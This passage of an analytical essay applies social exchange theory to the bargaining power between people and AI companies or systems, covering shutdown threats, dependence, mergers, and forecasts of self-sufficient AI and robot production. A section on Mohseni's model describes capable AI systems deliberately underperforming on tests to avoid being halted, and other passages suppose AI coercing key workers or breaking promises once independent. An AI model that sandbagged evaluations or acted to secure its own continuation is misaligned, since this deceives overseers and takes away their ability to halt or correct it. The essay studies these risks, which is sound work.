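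The ability to punish had little effect in these experiments mainly because people did not use it. When Molm removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more and their power to punish became more effective. When people had only one kind of power, the power to punish affected exchange as much as the power to reward.

Many theorists expected frequent coercion to provoke conflict when the other side can retaliate. Molm's results suggest that coercion can be fairly effective when people do use it, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* notes that several laboratory experiments, including Molm's, found that coercion or aggression deters aggression from others, while other research suggests that it provokes revenge.

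The experiments differ from people's relations with AI in important ways. An AI company can change its network, for instance by finding new suppliers, and can sometimes avoid a penalty by moving to another country. Nobody knows whether an AI system would respond to punishment as Molm's participants did. Her explanation of why the weaker side holds back is more likely to apply, because the weaker side is still made up of people who fear losing what they have.

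### Switching off, restricting and cutting supply

People and states can cost an AI company money by forbidding certain uses of its systems, cutting off its chips or electricity, or ordering it to switch a system off. These measures are a loss to the system itself only if it acts as if it wants something they would take away. Sienicki and Sienicki think that continued operation could become a means to some other goal of a system, but stress that this does not mean every capable system will resist intervention.

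Force is better at preventing harm than at obtaining a service. Blau observed that killing or imprisoning a man ends the danger he poses, but force cannot guarantee obedience, because people may choose to die instead. Switching off a dangerous AI system would likewise protect people from it, if the shutdown worked. But a hospital that switches off its diagnostic system gets no more diagnoses from it. When people want to keep using a system, threatening to switch it off helps them only if they never have to do it.

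That threat weakens as people come to rely on the system. Suppose a city uses an AI company's system to schedule its buses, and a week without the system would cost the city $2 million. The company demands new terms that would cost the city $5 million. If a week's shutdown would make the company back down, the city does better by switching the system off than by accepting the terms, so the company has reason to take the threat seriously.

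A few years later the same system also assigns hospital staff and balances the electricity supply, and a week without it would cost the city $40 million. The city can still legally switch it off, and the switch still works. But the company can now expect the city to accept any demand that costs less than $40 million. Molm's participants were in a similar position, since those who most needed better treatment also had reason to fear losing what they were already getting.

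This is worse when many institutions rely on the same system. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, they may fail together. A deliberate shutdown would have the same effect. A state could manage if one hospital lost its AI system for a week, because patients could go elsewhere, but not if every hospital lost the same system at once.

As in Mohseni's model, the threat also weakens as AI systems produce more. Suppose a regulator always detects when a company breaks a rule and can fine it $10 million. If breaking the rule earns the company $6 million, the fine deters it. If the company grows until the same violation earns $60 million, it can pay the fine and keep $50 million. A fine set as a share of revenue would keep pace with the company's growth. But people can impose such a fine only on a company that earns money and obeys courts, not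 on an AI system with no owner.

A weaker threat may still be strong enough. In the bus example, the city can still credibly refuse a demand that would cost it $50 million. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the capability–control gap, their term for the difference between what AI systems can do and how well developers, governments and other institutions can monitor and interrupt them. They note that a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

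The city would be in a better position if it could impose small penalties. If it can switch off bus scheduling alone, the threat again costs only $2 million to carry out, while the company still loses some revenue. This requires separate contracts for each service and staff who can schedule buses by hand. Regular practice without AI, like the hospital rehearsals described earlier, would lower the cost further. Small penalties for specific breaches are also closer to the consistent use of punishment that Molm thought necessary.

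### What a stronger party must secure

Blau also turned his list round to ask what someone must do to gain power and keep it. For each alternative that lets people avoid compliance, the power-holder needs something that closes it off. The examples are his, and the last column adds the comparison with Emerson:

| What the stronger party must secure | Blau's example | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
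| Indifference to what others offer | A gang leader avoids borrowing from his richer followers | Status and coalition |
| A monopoly over what others need | Only one child on the block has a bicycle | Alternatives |
| Protection from force | The powerful support law and order, and keep opponents out of government | Force, and coalitions that could use it |
| Values that keep people wanting the service | Materialistic values make wages matter more to employees | Withdrawal |

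AI companies need chips, electricity, skilled workers and customers, so they are far from indifferent to what people offer. But they can become indifferent to a particular group. For example, a game studio that has a digital replica of an actor's voice needs the actor less. An AI population acting for itself would have to be self-sufficient to be completely indifferent to people, and neither Cotra nor Lee thinks any AI has reached that point. There is therefore evidence of indifference to some workers now, but not to people in general.

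The evidence for monopoly is also weak at present. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model in December 2026, and many businesses can change models easily. Personal assistants may become an exception if, as Dorri and Zwick predict, stored histories concentrate the market.

An AI company could also try to reduce its customers' choices by merging with a rival. *Resource Dependence Dynamics* (2014) predicted that when two organisations merge, the partners they share will withdraw, depending partly on what alternatives those partners have. Data on advertising agencies confirmed that mergers provoke reactions. If customers of AI companies behave the same way, some will leave after a merger while they still have alternatives, and the merged company will have the most power over customers who have none.

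The law already shields AI companies from a good deal of force by protecting their property and contracts, as it does those of other businesses. Blau thought the powerful also need to resist political control over the terms on which they trade. AI companies have the money to lobby against such control, and pressure from technology companies is one of the reported obstacles to the Manchester Compact. But they do not always succeed, as the data centre votes show.

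AI systems have no such legal protection. They would gain some if lawmakers adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and sue for harm. Those rights would also give them one of Blau's four requirements of power. People would have to weigh this drawback against the peace that trade might bring.

Values may be the easiest requirement to meet without anyone planning it. Blau argued that giving people a benefit tends to raise their expectations, so that they come to want something they were once content to live without. Some evidence on AI users fits this. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people gave up more readily after losing an assistant, and in the study by Sharma and colleagues, potentially disempowering conversations received high ratings. Neither study shows that an AI company or system set out to make people want its services more. Oberman's model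 shows only that a system rewarded for approval could benefit from doing so.

Values can also reduce a stronger party's power. Blau pointed out that religious and political ideals can make material benefits seem less important, which frees believers from whoever supplies those benefits. But believers then depend on the movement that gives them their ideals. A movement that persuaded people to live without AI would weaken AI companies' power over its members, but it would gain power over those members itself.

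A single AI company may struggle to secure all four requirements, because its rivals want some of them for themselves. Each company wants its own customers to find it hard to leave and its rivals' customers to find it easy. Blau thought dominant groups with conflicting interests may still share an interest in preserving the existing distribution of power. AI companies might therefore disagree about whether users should be able to transfer their records, but oppose the same restrictions on data centres.

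### Absorbing a partner

A firm can also deal with a partner that constrains it by merging with that partner. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) studied American mergers from 1985 to 2000 and found that mutual dependence promoted such mergers, while power imbalance obstructed them.

Suppose two firms depend on each other equally, each with a dependence of 5, while in a second pair one firm's dependence is 9 and the other's is 1. Total dependence is 10 in both pairs, but the first pair should be more likely to merge. In the second pair, the weaker firm has more reason to want a merger, but its partner has little to gain from one.

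Ahern and Harford (2014) also found more mergers between industries with stronger customer-supplier ties, after allowing for factors such as industry size and valuation. This supports the finding about mutual dependence, though the reason may be somewhat different. When two firms have invested heavily in their relationship, each can exploit the other by threatening to leave, and a merger removes that danger. Firms may therefore merge to protect a joint investment as much as to escape a partner's power.

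These findings apply most directly to AI companies and their suppliers. An AI company and an electricity producer that depend heavily on each other are likely candidates for a merger. This could make other people's position worse, because a producer owned by the AI company would have little reason to refuse to supply it or to insist on conditions that protect the public, as an independent producer might.

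The findings are less informative about a state that relies on an AI company. A state can offer to buy shares as an investor would, and the owners may again refuse if they gain little. But a state can also change the law and force a sale, which none of the firms in the study could do to a partner. Whether it would risk this depends on how badly it would suffer if the company's staff left or its services failed.

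Mergers hardly apply to an AI population acting for itself, because a merger needs owners on both sides who can sell, and courts that will enforce the sale. At present AI systems do have owners, so in law there is nothing left for people to absorb. An owner has the right to switch a system off but, like the city with its buses, may be unable to use that right if it cannot manage without the system.

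## How long each operation stays open

People's dependence on AI and AI's dependence on people can change at different speeds. As people rely on AI more, it gets harder for them to withdraw from it or find alternatives. Giving AI status and forming coalitions stop working once AI can achieve all its goals without people. A city that cannot run its buses without an AI system has largely lost the option of switching it off, even if the system's servers would fail within weeks without human technicians.

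Emerson did not discuss how long each operation remains possible, but his definitions imply a condition that each one depends on. The signs in the last column apply those conditions to AI.

| Operation | What keeps it open | What would show it closing |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | People can give up what AI supplies and keep the land, energy and income they live on | Every year, firms and households without AI fall further behind those that have it |
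| Alternatives | A rival AI system, or enough trained people, could take over the work in time | Open-weight models fall further behind, or fewer people train for work that AI can do |
| Status | The stronger party wants something from people that it cannot get as easily elsewhere | An AI system behaves the same whatever people offer or withhold |
| Coalition | AI needs some input, and the people who control it can act together | The number of people it takes to keep AI running falls |

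Some of these changes are easier to reverse than others. A country that has stopped training specialists can start again, though it may take decades to rebuild their numbers. But once an AI population has mines, power stations and robots that run without people, the AIs will not need people again unless somebody seizes or destroys that equipment.

A coalition can also fail while AI still needs its members, if they cannot go without AI long enough to win. Similarly, on an illustrative path that Mohseni computed, AI's growing bargaining power pushes people below their pre-AI standard of living before AI becomes too independent for a deal to benefit both sides.

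### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI can do, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

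These are OpenAI's estimates for tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learned to keep the hardest tasks for themselves, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. The figures also don't mean that OpenAI could do 46% of its research without staff, because people still decided what was worth doing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI describes humans as "still central to AI development".

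Anthropic uses a different measure. Its AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means the AI completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and few occupations use AI as heavily, but the answer suggests that these researchers already rely a great deal on AI while AI research still depends on them.

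A more direct test of how much AI depends on people would be to see how far output fell if everyone stopped working. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that in every major part of the economy, output would always have fallen to zero. Tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what a farmer can grow, but without people they would stand idle. Cotra calls AI "adequate" in a field once it can make any progress there alone, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing AI would slow the field more than removing people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing people would speed the field up, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse.

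If we apply Mohseni's AI independence, θ, to a single field, it first rises above zero when AI becomes adequate, though Cotra does not make this comparison. Cotra thought AI was probably not yet adequate at AI research, because agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that it was. No company would hand its research over to agents that could barely do it, so people might not notice when agents first become able to.

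### Why automated research still needs physical work

Suppose AI could do 90% of AI research without people but could not run a power station. If people stopped working, the research would continue only until the electricity failed. Over any longer period, the AI population's independence would be close to zero, however good it was at research.

Better software can get more out of existing equipment. Cotra notes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems could at first multiply by turning themselves into smaller, more efficient models. These gains would eventually run out, and further growth would require more chips, buildings and electricity.

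Physical work will probably take longer to automate than research. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, argues that physical tasks are more varied and that data on how people do them is expensive to collect. A company with a perfect robot design would also need years to build millions of robots, whereas a developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away.

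Forethought expects an intermediate period in which AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, partly because people whose office work had lost its value would move into manual jobs. AI would then need a great deal of human labour, but this would not necessarily give the workers much power, because they would be competing with former office workers for jobs.

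The same applies if machines can do nearly everything. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy where people must still do one task in twenty. Workers released from the other nineteen tasks could do that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. Binder gives this as a reason why a few remaining human tasks would not slow growth much. It is also a reason why those tasks would give workers little leverage unless they united.

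But automating research could bring physical automation sooner. Cotra expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need.

### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

When AI can do this physical work too, people will have no labour left to withhold. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and multiplying for centuries.

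Without people, AI systems would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into chips, put up buildings and repair power lines. The systems would also have to survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms. The definition in Planned Obsolescence requires this equipment to exist already. If people chose to keep running the power stations themselves, their sudden death might leave even very capable AI systems without electricity. But Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can, because it would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

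In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median arrival time of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. This scepticism comes partly from writing about robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, Lee saw small wheeled robots delivering lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown since then, but they are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they need too much maintenance and earn too little.

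Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough AI to control them, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The human body can also work for decades and heal from small injuries. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week will not pay for itself. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots.

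Durability matters because the number of robots in use eventually levels off at yearly production multiplied by a robot's average working life. Factories making 10 million robots a year would keep 100 million in use if each lasted ten years, but only 5 million if each lasted six months.

AI would also need to know how to run the rest of industry. Lee thinks other industries depend on unwritten knowledge much as chip factories do. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to train AI on the many obscure components used to make chips than on chip production itself. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those components. She compares this to how developers automated coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, by training AI on a very broad range of examples.

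Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots, by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find a technology like this, but thinks it could take decades. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises such forecasts because hardly anyone has worked out how hard the technologies would be to build, even with vast numbers of capable AI workers.

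All these dates are personal judgements, and the evidence so far fits both views. But Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots cost, how often they need repair and how good their hands are. If factories kept adding specialised machines but few humanoid robots, and used people to carry parts to the machines and repair them, Lee would take that as a sign that people remain essential.

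Cotra also wants someone to map every stage of AI production and track how many people it takes. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems might be able to coerce or recruit that many, so a coalition could lose its power well before AI production stopped requiring people.

### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they do not trust this trend because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

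One forecast assumes that robots become so useful at the end of 2027 that money is no longer a constraint. In that forecast, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Factories and gears are the main limits on robot production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. Each humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Gear makers can expand that supply, since reducers are much easier to produce than chips.

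At 10 million a year, building 100 million robots, the bottom of Lee's range, would take ten years even if none wore out. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots helping to build more robots. They expect such help to matter eventually, so their estimates describe the early years of growth better than the later ones.

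Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. Today, extra factories are of limited use without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A fully automated economy could put nearly all its output into expansion. Binder calculated the maximum growth rate of such an economy from official American tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017.

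| Case | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy that reinvests as much as possible | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Fully automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Fully automated economy that does not burn fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Today's whole economy, just after AI becomes able to do all human work | Several years |

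Forethought also estimates that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. One of its methods compares the value of what American manufacturers produce each year with the value of their buildings and machines.

Binder's results assume that AI can already do all the work people do, including physical work, at a competitive cost, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. Binder does not think current systems are close to this. The calculation also assumes no new technology and American production methods from 2017, and Binder expects both assumptions to make the estimate too low. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. If Lee is right about repairs, early robots may not last that long.

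People's leverage could grow before it disappears. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and builders when AI first becomes able to do all human work. Factories may then employ more people than they do now. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Demand for human labour could therefore peak a few years before AI stops needing it.

### Promises that a growing power cannot make

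If people foresee that AI will need them less, they could try to secure a promise of good treatment while they still have leverage. Mohseni's proof shows why they may instead halt a change that could have benefited both sides. The proof holds within a model, so it does not predict whether or when people will do this.

The model has two periods. After the first, people can halt AI development and keep the current terms. If they let it continue, AI becomes more capable and more independent, and the two sides bargain again. AI may promise to keep giving people a good share, but people have no reason to believe it, because AI will later be strong enough to demand better terms. The same idea appears in research on war, where a state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it still can.

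Suppose people now get 30% of resources, which are four times as productive in their hands as before AI, and AI has a capability of 10. If development continues, AI's capability rises to 100 and its independence to 0.9, and resources become eight times as productive in human hands. AI will also have nearly all the bargaining power, and people will lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining fails. As in the earlier examples, people's payoff before AI was 0.63.

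| What happens | People's payoff | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| People halt development | 0.70 | 7 |
| Development continues, and AI keeps a promise to give people 20% | 0.80 | 80 |
| Development continues without a binding promise | 0.32 | 95 |

Both sides would do better with the promise than with a halt. But AI could later produce 90 without people, so it would no longer settle for 80. It would offer people a little under 5% of the resources, if that were enough to keep human work going. People who foresee this will halt development, and both sides will lose the gains they could have shared.

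An AI that cared enough about people would not need to make a promise. In this example, an AI that became fully independent would need an alignment of about 0.98 before people could safely let development continue. A moderate degree of alignment can even make a halt more likely, because it may win people a better deal in the first period, which gives them more to lose by going on.

A binding commitment would also solve the problem, but it must bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends creating one early, because people's leverage determines the terms they can get. If people wait, they have to bargain for the commitment from a weaker position.

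Mohseni assumes that people can halt development. Binder doubts they could do so for long, because a single country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than the rest. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to keep every other country from importing or developing them. People might therefore see that they were about to lose their leverage and still be unable to agree to stop.

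### Why a capable system might appear weak

People also need to know when to stop a system. If they will stop any system that proves highly capable, a highly capable system has reason to do badly on tests.

Mohseni sets out the conditions for this. To illustrate them, suppose a developer tests 100 AI systems, of which 20 are highly capable, and half of those 20 are misaligned. Running a weak system is worth 10 to people. Running a highly capable one is worth 20 if it is aligned and −60 if it is misaligned, an average of −20. People will therefore halt any system they know to be highly capable.

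Being allowed to continue is worth 10 to each system, and hiding its capability reduces its payoff by 1. The test detects 30% of those that hide. A highly capable system gets nothing if it is honest but an average of 6 if it hides, because it then has a 70% chance of continuing. All 20 highly capable systems therefore hide, and about 14 escape detection. People gain 800 from the weak systems and lose 280 on these 14, for a net gain of 520. In this example, hiding would stop being worthwhile only if the test detected more than 90% of the systems that hide.

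Aligned systems also hide their capabilities, and they have even more reason to if they value the good they could do by continuing to operate. Catching a system hiding its capabilities therefore does not show that it is misaligned. This finding holds only if the system wants to continue and understands what the test is for, and if highly capable systems are fairly rare. If more than about 42% of the systems in the example were highly capable, it would be too risky for people to trust a weak test result.

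Mohseni advises people not to base the decision to halt on capability alone, and to monitor how much AI depends on them. Counting the people who work in mines, power stations and chip factories is useful because an AI system cannot change the count by deliberately failing a test. But the count reflects only the work that companies have already automated. If AI could do much more than companies had asked of it, its need for people could fall faster than the count.

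### What could outlast self-sufficiency

A self-sufficient AI could survive and grow without people, but it might still want something from them. If it wanted people's company above all, it would get almost nothing it valued from a world without them, so its independence in Mohseni's sense would be close to zero.

Status could therefore outlast self-sufficiency, if developers succeeded in training AI to want something that only people can give and AI cannot imitate. Even then, the AI might want it only from a few people, and the rest would have no leverage. Mitochondria offer a warning about how such a relationship could develop. They supply energy inside most complex cells and descend from independent organisms. They have lasted because their hosts still need them, but most of their genes have moved into the host's nucleus, which put the host in control. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*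 lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired a pathway that made them unnecessary.

Withdrawal could remain open if AI left people the land, energy and materials they live on. Rapid AI growth would make this difficult. Suppose a self-sufficient AI population used 1% as much energy as people do and doubled its use every year. It would be using more energy than people in less than seven years, unless its goals were limited enough for it to stop growing first.

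People could still turn to human experts as an alternative if they had kept training experts and had the resources to support them. They could turn to a different AI system only if it cared about people or if someone who controlled it told it to help.

Coalition has the weakest prospects, because people would have no labour left to withhold. They might jointly own land or minerals that AI wanted, but an AI that needed nothing else from them could take these unless someone could enforce their ownership.

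If companies or governments still controlled a self-sufficient AI population, people would apply the operations to those owners instead. The owners might still want customers, votes or public approval, which would let other people bargain with them. But Binder warns that a government whose income and army both came from machines could ignore most of its citizens. Most people could then no longer use status or coalition, even though humans were still in charge.
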